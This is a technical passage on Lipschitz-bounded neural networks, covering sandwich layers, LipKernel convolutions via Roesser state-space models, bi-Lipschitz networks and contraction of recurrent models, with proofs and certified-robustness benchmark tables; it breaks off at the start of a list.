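$$2\|A^\top w\|^2=2\|w\|^2-2\|B^\top w\|^2\le2\sqrt2\,w^\top B\Delta h-2\|B^\top w\|^2=\|\Delta h\|^2-\|\Delta h-\sqrt2B^\top w\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is at most $\|\Delta h\|^2$. The first scaling has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt\gamma$, each sandwich layer has at most 1, and the output layer has at most $\sqrt\gamma$ because $\|B_L\|\le1$. Multiplying these gives a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma$ for the whole network.

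The proof works only if the activation slopes are never negative. In the two-neuron example, the hidden layer would double distances if one neuron had slope 1 and the other slope −1.

### One neuron, and the roles of A, B and Ψ

With one input and one neuron, $X$ cancels and only $Y$ matters. For $Y=0.5$ the Cayley transform gives, as before, $A=0.6$ and $B=-0.8$. The layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=0.6\sqrt2\,\psi\,\sigma\Big(-\frac{0.8\sqrt2}{\psi}h_{\text{in}}+b\Big),$$

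and its slope is $2\cdot0.6\cdot(-0.8)=-0.96$ times the slope of $\sigma$. The greatest slope is therefore 0.96 in magnitude, whatever $\psi$ and $b$ are. An even split, $|A|=|B|=1/\sqrt2$, would give exactly 1. At $Y=0$ the neuron receives no input, and at $Y=1$ its output goes nowhere, so the slope is zero in both cases.

In larger layers, $B$ determines which combinations of inputs reach the neurons, and $A^\top$ determines which combinations of activations leave the layer. $\Psi$ reshapes the activation. For example, $\psi\tanh(v/\psi)$ still has a slope of at most 1 but levels off at $\pm\psi$ instead of $\pm1$, so training can adjust where each neuron saturates. For ReLU, $\psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v/\psi+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+\psi b)$, so $\Psi$ only rescales the bias. This adds no new functions, although it may affect how training proceeds. Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default.

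The square matrix $A$ adds parameters. A layer with $p$ inputs and $q$ neurons has $q^2+pq$ free parameters in $X$ and $Y$, compared with $pq$ in an ordinary weight matrix. To compare networks of equal size, Wang and Manchester had to make the sandwich networks narrower.

### Every network that satisfies the inequality

The derivation shows that the formulas always give weights that satisfy the LMI. The completeness theorem states the converse, that every network whose weights satisfy the LMI can be written using these formulas. Given weights and multipliers that satisfy the LMI, we set $\Psi_k=\Lambda_k^{1/2}$. The formula for $W_0$ then determines $B_0$. The LMI implies that $I-B_0B_0^\top$ is positive semidefinite, so it has a factor $A_0$ with $A_0A_0^\top=I-B_0B_0^\top$. The formula for $W_1$ then determines $B_1$, and so on through the network. If some $A_k$ is not invertible, we use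 a pseudoinverse.

Wang and Manchester prove a similar result for a single linear layer. If $\sigma$ is the identity, the layer multiplies its input by $2A^\top B$, and every matrix of norm at most 1 has this form. Their proof works on one singular value $s$ at a time and splits it into

$$a=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s}+\sqrt{1-s}\big),\qquad b=\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+s}-\sqrt{1-s}\big),$$

for which $a^2+b^2=1$ and $2ab=s$. For $s=0.96$ these are 0.8 and 0.6.

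Sandwich networks also include every ReLU network whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1, since such a network satisfies the LMI with $\gamma=1$ and $\Lambda_k=I$. This covers two of the layers that Wang and Manchester used for comparison. Orthogonal layers use the Cayley transform to make the weight matrix itself orthogonal. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale a free matrix $V$ to

$$W=VD^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j|V^\top V|_{ij}.$$

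Each diagonal entry of $D-V^\top V$ is at least the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is positive semidefinite and therefore $W^\top W\preceq I$. The third baseline was the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) described earlier. Unlike the sandwich layer, it also passes on its input unchanged.

### Weight matrices with norm above 1

The weight matrices in a sandwich network can stretch vectors even when the whole network does not. In the two-neuron example, both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, but $W_1$ sends the direction stretched by $W_0$ to zero. With $\Psi_k=I$ throughout, the formula for the middle layers allows norms up to 2. Layers that hold every norm at 1 exclude all weight matrices that stretch vectors.

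Wang and Manchester measured the effect by fitting a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1. No continuous function can follow the jumps, so the best fit under a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ is a ramp of slope $\gamma$. They trained networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters on 300 points and then searched for the steepest slope. The table gives that slope as a percentage of the bound:

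| Bound γ | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

At $\gamma=10$, the sandwich network reached a slope of at least 9.4, while the SLL network reached about 6.8. Part of the difference may come from the optimizer rather than the bound, because a low slope can also mean that training stopped before reaching the steepest slope the layer allows.

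In the sandwich network with $\gamma=1$, the product of the nine weight matrices' norms was 65.9, a geometric mean of about 1.6 per matrix. In the AOL and orthogonal networks, each individual layer came within 1% of its own Lipschitz bound, so the slack in those networks arose from composing the layers.

SLL probably loses tightness at larger $\gamma$ because its layers are built for a bound of 1, and their input or output is usually rescaled to get another bound. Wang and Manchester show by example that rescaling misses some weights that satisfy the corresponding LMI.

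### Convolutions in the Fourier domain

A convolutional layer applies one small array of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. This is a linear map, so the sandwich construction still applies, but for 64 channels and a 32×32 image, the Cayley transform would require inverting a matrix with 65,536 rows.

Wang and Manchester avoid this with a technique that Trockman and Kolter used earlier for orthogonal layers. The convolutions are circular, meaning that the image wraps around at its edges. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns a circular convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Transposing or inverting the convolution then only requires transposing or inverting these small matrices, so the layer can apply the Cayley transform one frequency at a time. A suitably scaled FFT preserves length, so a bound that holds at every frequency also holds for the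 whole image.

The activation acts on pixels, not frequencies, so each layer has to switch back and forth:

1. Transform the input and multiply it by $\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B$ at each frequency.
2. Transform back to pixels, add the bias and apply $\sigma$.
3. Transform again and multiply by $\sqrt2\,A^*\Psi$, where the star marks the complex version of the transpose.
4. Transform back to pixels.

$\Psi$ has one entry per channel, so the scaling is the same at every pixel. For an $s\times s$ image and $q$ output channels, symmetry reduces the work to inverting $s(\lfloor s/2\rfloor+1)$ complex $q\times q$ matrices. The example above requires inverting 544 matrices of size 64×64.

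After training, one can store the matrices for each frequency, but each layer still needs its four transforms. Converting the result back into an ordinary convolution doesn't help much, because the constrained kernel is generally as large as the image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls such kernels computationally prohibitive. Networks with small constrained kernels ran orders of magnitude faster in the tests reported in *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

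### Image classification in 2023

Wang and Manchester reported two kinds of robust accuracy. Empirical accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, here the AutoAttack suite, and a stronger attack might lower it. Certified accuracy, as in the equilibrium-network experiments, counts only the correct answers that the Lipschitz bound guarantees. Wang and Manchester trained different networks for the two measurements, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

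The empirical results below are for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A perturbation of 36/255 has a Euclidean length of about 0.14, measured over the whole image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data and model | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AOL | 48M | 31.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 73 |
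| CIFAR-100, orthogonal | 48M | 52.2% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 55 |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 118M | 54.8% | 44.0% | 27.6% | 121 |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 3M | 54.2% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 19 |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 48M | 57.5% | 48.5% | 32.9% | 78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, orthogonal | 43M | 30.9% | 26.0% | 17.7% | 89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL | 314M | 30.3% | 24.6% | 15.7% | 363 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, sandwich | 10M | 34.7% | 29.3% | 20.5% | 60 |

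The sandwich network with 3 million parameters roughly matched an SLL network with 118 million. But on CIFAR-10, an SLL network with 41 million parameters slightly beat a sandwich network with 3 million.

With a suitable bound $\gamma$, every type except AOL was more accurate on unperturbed images than a network with no bound, but accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too small. Under large perturbations, the smallest bounds usually gave the highest accuracy.

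The certified results were closer. For these, Wang and Manchester rescaled each row of the last weight matrix to norm 1, which tends to help when there are many classes. They took the SLL figures from the paper that introduced SLL.

| Data and model | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SLL small | 41M | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL extra large | 236M | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
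| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 26M | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL small | 167M | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL extra large | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network had the highest accuracy in every column, and even the small one beat the sandwich network at the two larger perturbations. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size. Sandwich layers therefore had a clear advantage in accuracy per parameter, but they did not have the best certified accuracy on every data set.

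Later papers have tested sandwich layers on other problems. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) proposes a competing layer but reports the best average rank for ordinary accuracy for sandwich layers, 2.02 against 2.72 for the better version of its own layer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses Lipschitz networks to find regions of states that a controller can provably keep a system inside. For a pendulum, the verified region covered 73.75% of the state space with sandwich layers, 61.31% with orthogonal layers and 59.52% with weights divided by their spectral norm. The choice made little difference for a pole balanced on a cart, where all three covered between 5.3% and 5.4%.

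### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Orthogonal layers now lead in certified image classification. BRONet (2025) builds its weights from the reflection $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which is orthogonal for any $V$ of full column rank. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead move orthogonal matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices during training, and they replace convolutions with shifts of the image. They compare certified accuracy without extra training data:

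| Model | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, 26M and 39M | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| BRONet, 68M and 75M | 40.2% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt, 64M | 41.3% | 21.8% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | 44.1% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

The 2023 sandwich networks are well behind at the small perturbation, but at the large one they equal or beat BRONet with about half the parameters. On the full ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at 36/255.

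These leaders rely on the plain product of layer bounds, which seems at odds with the square-wave experiment. The activation explains much of the discrepancy. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged, so neither its activation nor its orthogonal matrices shrink a small change in the input. The product of norms therefore overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant only slightly. But the absolute value has slope −1 for negative inputs, which violates the slope restriction that the sandwich proof requires.

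Much of the progress also has little to do with the layer. When researchers added generated images to the training set and used recent architectures, seven ways of bounding the layers, including those of SLL and BRONet, all certified between 47.4% and 49.1% of CIFAR-100 images at a radius of 36/255. The older Cayley-based orthogonal layers reached 48.7%, up from 29.2% in their original form. The largest LipNeXt model reached 55.2%. That comparison did not include sandwich layers, so it is unknown how they would perform with the same training. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions because, they argue, the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius.

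Kuang and colleagues go further and argue that the matrix inequality is unnecessary for training. Besides classifiers, they trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned norm. Their product-based networks had the lowest reconstruction error at every compression level tested.

### Monotone and invertible networks

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a network can stretch distances. Some applications also need a limit on how far it can shrink them. A function is bi-Lipschitz if

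$$\mu\|a-b\|\le\|f(a)-f(b)\|\le\nu\|a-b\|\quad\text{for all }a\text{ and }b,$$

with $\mu>0$. Two different inputs then never give the same output. When input and output have the same dimension, $f$ is also invertible.

Any Lipschitz-bounded network $N$ with equal input and output dimensions yields such a function. Set $f(x)=x+N(x)$ and give $N$ the bound 0.5. Then $f$ stretches distances by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It is also strongly monotone, since

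$$(a-b)^\top\big(f(a)-f(b)\big)\ge(1-0.5)\,\|a-b\|^2 .$$

The factors multiply across layers, so the guarantee becomes looser as the network gets deeper. Ten such layers in a row guarantee only a range from about 0.001 to 58.

*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) introduces a "feed-through" layer with certified bounds on both monotonicity and sensitivity. Its BiLipNet alternates these layers with orthogonal ones, and the paper reports much tighter bounds than for residual networks that use spectral normalization. The orthogonal layers preserve distances, so they don't loosen the bounds, and they add functions that monotone layers can't represent, such as $f(x)=-x$. A Cayley transform alone can't produce this function in one dimension, because it only gives matrices with determinant 1. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026), which extends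 the alternating design to models with memory, adds a trainable reflection to obtain determinant −1.

A bi-Lipschitz network $g$ can also serve as a cost function that is easy to minimize. The PLNet, from the same 2024 paper, puts a quadratic output layer on a BiLipNet, for example $f(x)=\tfrac12\|g(x)\|^2+c$. The lower bound on $g$ implies

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu^2\,(f(x)-c),$$

a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The gradient can vanish only where $f$ equals its minimum $c$, and invertibility makes that point unique. The function need not be convex. In one test, PLNets learned a surrogate for the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimizers, with sine ripples added to create many local minima. The surrogate has a single minimum by construction, so it can't reproduce the ripples' false minima.

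## Convolutional layers described as dynamical systems

The sandwich convolution works in the Fourier domain, and its kernel is generally as large as the image. Control engineers also describe a convolution as a small linear system that moves along the signal and stores the last few inputs. With this description, the kernel can stay small, and the size of the matrix inequality doesn't depend on the length of the signal.

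### The kernel as a shift register

A one-dimensional convolution with a kernel of length 3 computes

$$y[i]=K_0u[i]+K_1u[i-1]+K_2u[i-2]+b .$$

At each step it needs the new input and the two before it. Store those two in a state $x[i]=(u[i-2],\,u[i-1])$. When a new input arrives, the older entry drops out and the newer one takes its place:

$$x[i+1]=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}x[i]+\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}u[i],\qquad y[i]=\begin{bmatrix}K_2&K_1\end{bmatrix}x[i]+K_0u[i]+b .$$

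Engineers call this a shift register. If the inputs are 5, 7 and 4, the state is (5, 7) when the 4 arrives and (7, 4) afterwards. If all three kernel entries are 1/3 and there is no bias, the output when the 4 arrives is the average of the three inputs, 16/3.

In the usual notation, the four matrices are $A$, $B$, $C=[K_2\ K_1]$ and $D=K_0$. $A$ and $B$ are fixed because they only move data, so all trainable parameters are in $C$ and $D$. With several channels, each stored input is a vector and each $K_t$ is a matrix. A kernel that also uses future inputs can be shifted to fit the same form, which only delays the output.

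Earlier LMI methods represented the convolution as one large sparse matrix applied to the whole signal, so a signal with 1,000 samples needed about 1,000 rows per channel. To analyze trained networks, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, replaced that matrix with the shift register. For the kernel above, the register needs two states per input channel, however long the signal is.

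### Dissipative layers

A layer is dissipative if the energy it puts out never exceeds the energy it has received. For a Lipschitz bound, the energy has to measure differences between two signals. Take two input signals that differ by $\Delta u$, and choose positive definite matrices $S_{\rm in}$ and $S_{\rm out}$ that set how much each direction counts. The requirement is

$$\sum_i\Delta y[i]^\top S_{\rm out}\,\Delta y[i]\ \le\ \sum_i\Delta u[i]^\top S_{\rm in}\,\Delta u[i] .$$

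A layer with memory can receive energy at one step and release it later. The state is therefore assigned a stored energy $\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ with $P\succ0$, and the output energy at each step must be at most the input energy minus the increase in stored energy. Summing over all steps gives the condition above, because the register starts empty and the stored energy is never negative.

For the moving average, one suitable choice is $S_{\rm in}=S_{\rm out}=1$ and $P=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. An input difference then has energy $\Delta u^2$ on arrival, of which the register holds two thirds after one step, one third after two and nothing after three. So the energy available for the output is

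$$\tfrac13\big(\Delta u[i]^2+\Delta u[i-1]^2+\Delta u[i-2]^2\big).$$

The output energy is the square of the average of the three differences. This never exceeds the average of their squares, so the layer is dissipative and its Lipschitz bound is 1.

### Matching the energies of successive layers

The layers combine into a network if each layer's $S_{\rm out}$ is the next layer's $S_{\rm in}$. Number these matrices $S_0,S_1,\dots,S_l$, and set $S_0=\gamma^2I$ at the input and $S_l=I$ at the output. Each layer's output energy is then the next layer's input energy, and chaining the inequalities leaves

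$$\|\Delta y_l\|^2\ \le\ \gamma^2\|\Delta u_1\|^2 ,$$

which is the Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

Bounding each layer separately amounts to allowing only multiples of the identity for $S_k$. For the earlier two-neuron network $\sigma(x+b_1)-\sigma(x+b_2)$, with hidden differences $\Delta z_1$ and $\Delta z_2$, this gives only the product of norms, 2. Now choose

$$S_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

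which counts only $(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2$. (This matrix is only semidefinite, but the argument still works.) Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so that energy is at most $\Delta x^2$, and the bound drops to 1. Pauli and colleagues draw the same contrast in *LipKernel* for a network with two neurons per layer. Following the differences through the layers with ellipses gave a bound of 1, while circles gave almost 2.

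The user can also choose the matrices at the two ends. The choice of $S_0$ can account for larger expected disturbances in some input directions, and the choice of $S_l$ can give some classes more importance than others.

### The one-dimensional construction

An activation after the convolution adds its slope constraint, as in LipSDP. With $\hat C=[C\ \ D]$ and a diagonal multiplier $\Lambda$, the layer is dissipative if

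$$\begin{bmatrix}F&-\hat C^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda\hat C&2\Lambda-S_{\rm out}\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad F=\begin{bmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB\\-B^\top PA&S_{\rm in}-B^\top PB\end{bmatrix}.$$

The block $F$ gives the energy available for the output, as a quadratic form in the state and the new input. For the moving average, $F$ is one third of the identity. A fully connected layer has no state, so $F$ contains only $S_{\rm in}$ and $\hat C$ contains only the weight matrix.

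Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, found a direct parameterization of this inequality. It has two steps, and the first makes $F$ positive definite. Take a free matrix $H$ and a small $\varepsilon>0$, and set $P=T^{-1}$ with

$$T=\sum_{k\ge0}A^k\big(BS_{\rm in}^{-1}B^\top+H^\top H+\varepsilon I\big)(A^\top)^k .$$

Without the terms in $H$ and $\varepsilon$, this is a controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how far inputs can push each part of the state. The sum is finite because the register forgets everything after a few shifts. For a kernel of length 3, $A^2=0$ and only two terms remain. Subtracting $ATA^\top$ from $T$ cancels all terms but the first, so

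$$T-ATA^\top-BS_{\rm in}^{-1}B^\top=H^\top H+\varepsilon I\succ0 ,$$

and by Schur complements this is equivalent to $F\succ0$.

$H$ determines how the layer divides the input energy among the kernel entries. With $S_{\rm in}=1$, $H=0$ and a tiny $\varepsilon$, $F$ is close to $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,0)$, which allots nearly all the energy to the oldest input. With $H^\top H=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac32,\tfrac12)$, $T$ is $\mathrm{diag}(3,\tfrac32)$, and $T^{-1}$ is the $P$ of the moving average, which weights all three inputs equally.

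The second step supplies the kernel. The Cayley transform produces matrices $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$. Factor $F=L_F^\top L_F$, take a positive diagonal matrix $\Psi$ with $\Lambda=\Psi^2$, and set

$$[C\ \ D]=\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}V^\top L_F,\qquad S_{\rm out}=2\Psi U^\top U\Psi .$$

To check the inequality, take the Schur complement with respect to $F$. It is

$$2\Lambda-S_{\rm out}-\Lambda\hat CF^{-1}\hat C^\top\Lambda=2\Psi\,(I-U^\top U-V^\top V)\,\Psi=0 .$$

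In the running example, $\Psi=1$, $U=1/\sqrt2$ and $V=(1,1,1)/\sqrt6$ give the kernel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and $S_{\rm out}=1$. A smaller $U$ would allow larger kernel entries but would lower $S_{\rm out}$. Because $S_{\rm out}$ becomes the next layer's $S_{\rm in}$, that layer would then have less energy to pass on.

The sizes of these matrices depend on the kernel size and the number of channels, so the same certificate covers signals of any length. Pauli, Wang and colleagues tried the construction on electrocardiograms, which are one-dimensional signals.

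### Two dimensions: the Roesser model

In an image, there is no single direction in which to move the register. The Roesser model, which Roesser introduced for image processing in 1975, uses two states, one that moves down the rows and one that moves along the columns. For a 2×2 kernel with entries $K_{st}$, where $s$ counts rows back and $t$ counts columns back, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
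x_2[i,j+1]&=u[i,j],\\
x_1[i+1,j]&=K_{11}x_2[i,j]+K_{10}u[i,j],\\
y[i,j]&=x_1[i,j]+K_{01}x_2[i,j]+K_{00}u[i,j]+b .
\end{aligned}$$

The state $x_2$ stores the pixel to the left. The state $x_1$ stores the partial sum that the row above contributes to the current output. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives the ordinary convolution.

*State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) gives a general formula for these representations. For a 3×3 kernel with $c_{\rm in}$ input and $c_{\rm out}$ output channels, the model has $2c_{\rm out}+2c_{\rm in}$ states, or 256 for 64 channels on each side. When the two channel numbers are equal and the kernel's last matrix has full rank, no Roesser model of the layer has fewer states. Earlier work derived such models with symbolic software, which was too slow for large layers,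 whereas this formula only requires copying kernel entries into place.

The layer inequality keeps its form, but $P$ now has two separate blocks, $P_1$ for energy that moves down and $P_2$ for energy that moves across. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) explains that for a one-dimensional convolution without an activation, the inequality holds for some $P$ exactly when the layer is dissipative for the given $S_{\rm in}$ and $S_{\rm out}$. In two dimensions, satisfying the inequality still guarantees dissipativity, but some dissipative layers may fail it, and the result can depend on which state-space model is used for the same kernel. Adding redundant states has sometimes given tighter bounds.

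The proof assumes that the image is surrounded by zeros and that the output includes everything the kernel produces beyond the image's edges. Practical networks usually crop that output, but cropping cannot increase the output's energy, so the bound holds for every kind of zero-padding.

### LipKernel

LipKernel turns the two-dimensional inequality into a direct parameterization. The Gramian step can't be reused directly because the two-dimensional version of the equation for $T$ has no general solution. But in the Roesser model of a convolution, $x_2$ never depends on $x_1$, so Pauli and colleagues first compute $P_2$ with the same finite sum as before, then use it to compute $P_1$.

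For a 3×3 kernel, this construction leaves the six matrices that act on earlier rows as unconstrained parameters and uses a Cayley transform to compute the three that act on the current row. If training makes the entries of those six matrices large, $P_1$ and $S_{\rm out}$ shrink to compensate, and the later layers have to attenuate more.

The construction also needs a certain matrix to be positive definite. LipKernel ensures this by making each diagonal entry of the matrix, after a rescaling, larger than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. Some positive definite matrices don't meet this condition, so the formula may miss kernels that satisfy the layer inequality. For fully connected layers, LipKernel uses the sandwich layer's formula, which can produce every layer that satisfies the inequality.

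Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small block of pixels with its average or maximum. If the pooling step has Lipschitz constant $\mu$, it suffices to replace $S_{\rm out}$ in the inequality with $\mu^2S_{\rm out}$. Averaging over separate 2×2 blocks has $\mu=\tfrac12$, and taking the maximum over separate blocks has $\mu=1$.

With maximum pooling, $S_{\rm out}$ must also be diagonal. Suppose it measured only the difference between two channels, and one pixel rises by 1 in both. This change has zero energy before pooling. But if the pixel is the maximum of its block only in the first channel, only that channel's output rises, so the change has nonzero energy after pooling. Average pooling doesn't need this restriction because it acts on both channels in the same way.

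The last layer has no activation and its $S_{\rm out}$ is already fixed. For $S_{\rm out}=I$, its weight matrix is $V^\top L$, where $V$ comes from another Cayley transform and $L^\top L$ is the energy matrix from the previous layer.

After training, one extracts the kernel entries from the state-space matrices and discards the rest. The result is an ordinary convolution with a small kernel, which standard software can run.

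### Comparison with Fourier-domain convolution

The sandwich convolution requires circular padding. Wang and Manchester's code also accepts only images whose side length is a power of two, and their construction doesn't include pooling. LipKernel allows zero-padding, pooling, and strides that move the kernel several pixels at a time.

Both methods invert matrices at every training step. For a 3×3 kernel with 64 channels, the largest matrix that LipKernel inverts or factorizes has 192 rows, regardless of image size. The sandwich layer inverts 544 complex 64×64 matrices for a 32×32 image, and more for a larger one. LipKernel needs fewer operations, but that may not make training faster, because graphics processors handle many small matrices efficiently in parallel. Pauli and colleagues didn't time the training.

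Pauli and colleagues timed inference, the evaluation of a finished layer, on an ordinary notebook computer, using random weights and varying the number of channels, image size and kernel size. LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich layers and Fourier-domain orthogonal layers took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, two to three orders of magnitude longer. Pauli and colleagues say this difference could let a controller run 100 times a second instead of once every ten seconds.

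Part of that gap may be avoidable. Pauli and colleagues include matrix inversion in the sandwich layer's computation at inference, but one can store the inverses after training.

### Accuracy on handwritten digits

Pauli and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST, with the images enlarged to 32×32 pixels. The first architecture had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, 4×4 kernels and a stride of 2, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. The results are averages over three training runs of 20 epochs each.

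| Model | Certified bound | Largest observed | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 221.7 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
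| LipKernel | 2 | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| Orthogonal | 4 | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| Sandwich | 4 | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

Sandwich layers were the most accurate at every bound, and LipKernel came within a percentage point of them on unperturbed images. LipKernel's advantage over orthogonal layers was 2 points at a bound of 1 but only 0.1 at a bound of 4. LipKernel's observed sensitivity was 95% of the certified bound when the bound was 1 and 78% when it was 4.

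On the second architecture, which replaced the strides with average pooling, LipKernel was more accurate than almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) on unperturbed images at all three bounds, for example 91.7% against 88.7% at a bound of 1. But its certificates were looser, with an observed sensitivity of 61% to 76% of the bound, compared with 73% to 93% for AOL. For perturbations of 108/255, AOL certified more images at bounds of 2 and 4.

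Results under actual attacks were less consistent. At a bound of 1, attacks of length 3 left LipKernel with 67.8% accuracy in the first architecture, compared with 60.4% for orthogonal layers. At a bound of 4, LipKernel fell to 39.7%, below orthogonal layers at 46.0%. The unconstrained network kept 59.6%, but this was probably due to a weak attack more than a robust network. Its accuracy fell only ten points when the attack length rose from 1 to 3, and attacks that get stuck often produce such a plateau.

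MNIST is an easy dataset, and these networks are far smaller than the sandwich networks Wang and Manchester trained on color photographs, which have tens of millions of parameters. Pauli and colleagues report no LipKernel accuracies on harder images or in deeper networks, where the looseness they saw at larger bounds could matter more. They recommend the method for real-time control because of its short inference times but did not test it in a controller.

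## Contraction and incremental constraints on dynamical models

The shift register of a convolution discards every input after a few steps. A recurrent model feeds its state back into itself, so it can retain a disturbance forever or amplify it, and it needs a separate guarantee of contraction.

### Rate and overshoot

A model $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ is contracting if there are numbers $\beta>0$ and $0\le\alpha<1$ such that any two trajectories $x^a$ and $x^b$ with the same input satisfy

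$$\|x^a_t-x^b_t\|\ \le\ \beta\,\alpha^t\,\|x^a_0-x^b_0\|\quad\text{for all }t .$$

The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must work for every input sequence. The rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the trajectories approach each other, and the overshoot $\beta$ allows them to move apart first. For example, the earlier stable matrix has 0.5 and 2 in its first row and zeros in its second. If two trajectories start $(0,1)$ apart, their differences at the next steps are $(2,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$. The distance doubles once and then halves at every step. For $\alpha=0.5$, the smallest overshoot that covers all starting states is $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$.

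To prove contraction, it is enough to find a matrix $P\succ0$ for which the quadratic distance $V_t=\Delta x_t^\top P\,\Delta x_t$ between the trajectories shrinks at every step, so that $V_{t+1}\le\alpha^2V_t$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $P$. Then

$$c_1\|\Delta x_t\|^2\ \le\ V_t\ \le\ \alpha^{2t}V_0\ \le\ c_2\,\alpha^{2t}\|\Delta x_0\|^2 .$$

Dividing by $c_1$ and taking square roots gives the definition with $\beta=\sqrt{c_2/c_1}$. For the matrix above, $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,6)$ proves a rate of 0.96 with an overshoot of 2.4, while $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ proves a rate of 0.54 with an overshoot of 10.

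$V$ is called an incremental Lyapunov function. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett proved in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) that a system with differentiable dynamics is contracting if and only if it has such a function of two states, which need not be quadratic. For a fixed input sequence, one such function is the sum of the current and all future squared distances between the two trajectories. This sum falls at each step by the current squared distance, and contraction keeps it to at most $\beta^2/(1-\alpha^2)$ times the current squared distance.

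### A model that is stable but not contracting

The differences between trajectories of a linear model obey $\Delta x_{t+1}=A\,\Delta x_t$, the same equation as the model without input. If the state returns to zero without input, any two trajectories with the same input also converge. Nonlinear models lack this property. Consider a recurrent network with one state and two ReLU neurons:

$$x_{t+1}=g(x_t)+u_t,\qquad g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac43),\qquad y_t=x_t .$$

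The function $g$ is zero up to 1, rises with slope 2 until $\tfrac43$, and equals $x/2$ from there on. Since $|g(x)|\le|x|/2$ everywhere, the model is stable in three familiar ways:

- Without input, the state at least halves at each step, so zero is a stable equilibrium that every trajectory approaches.
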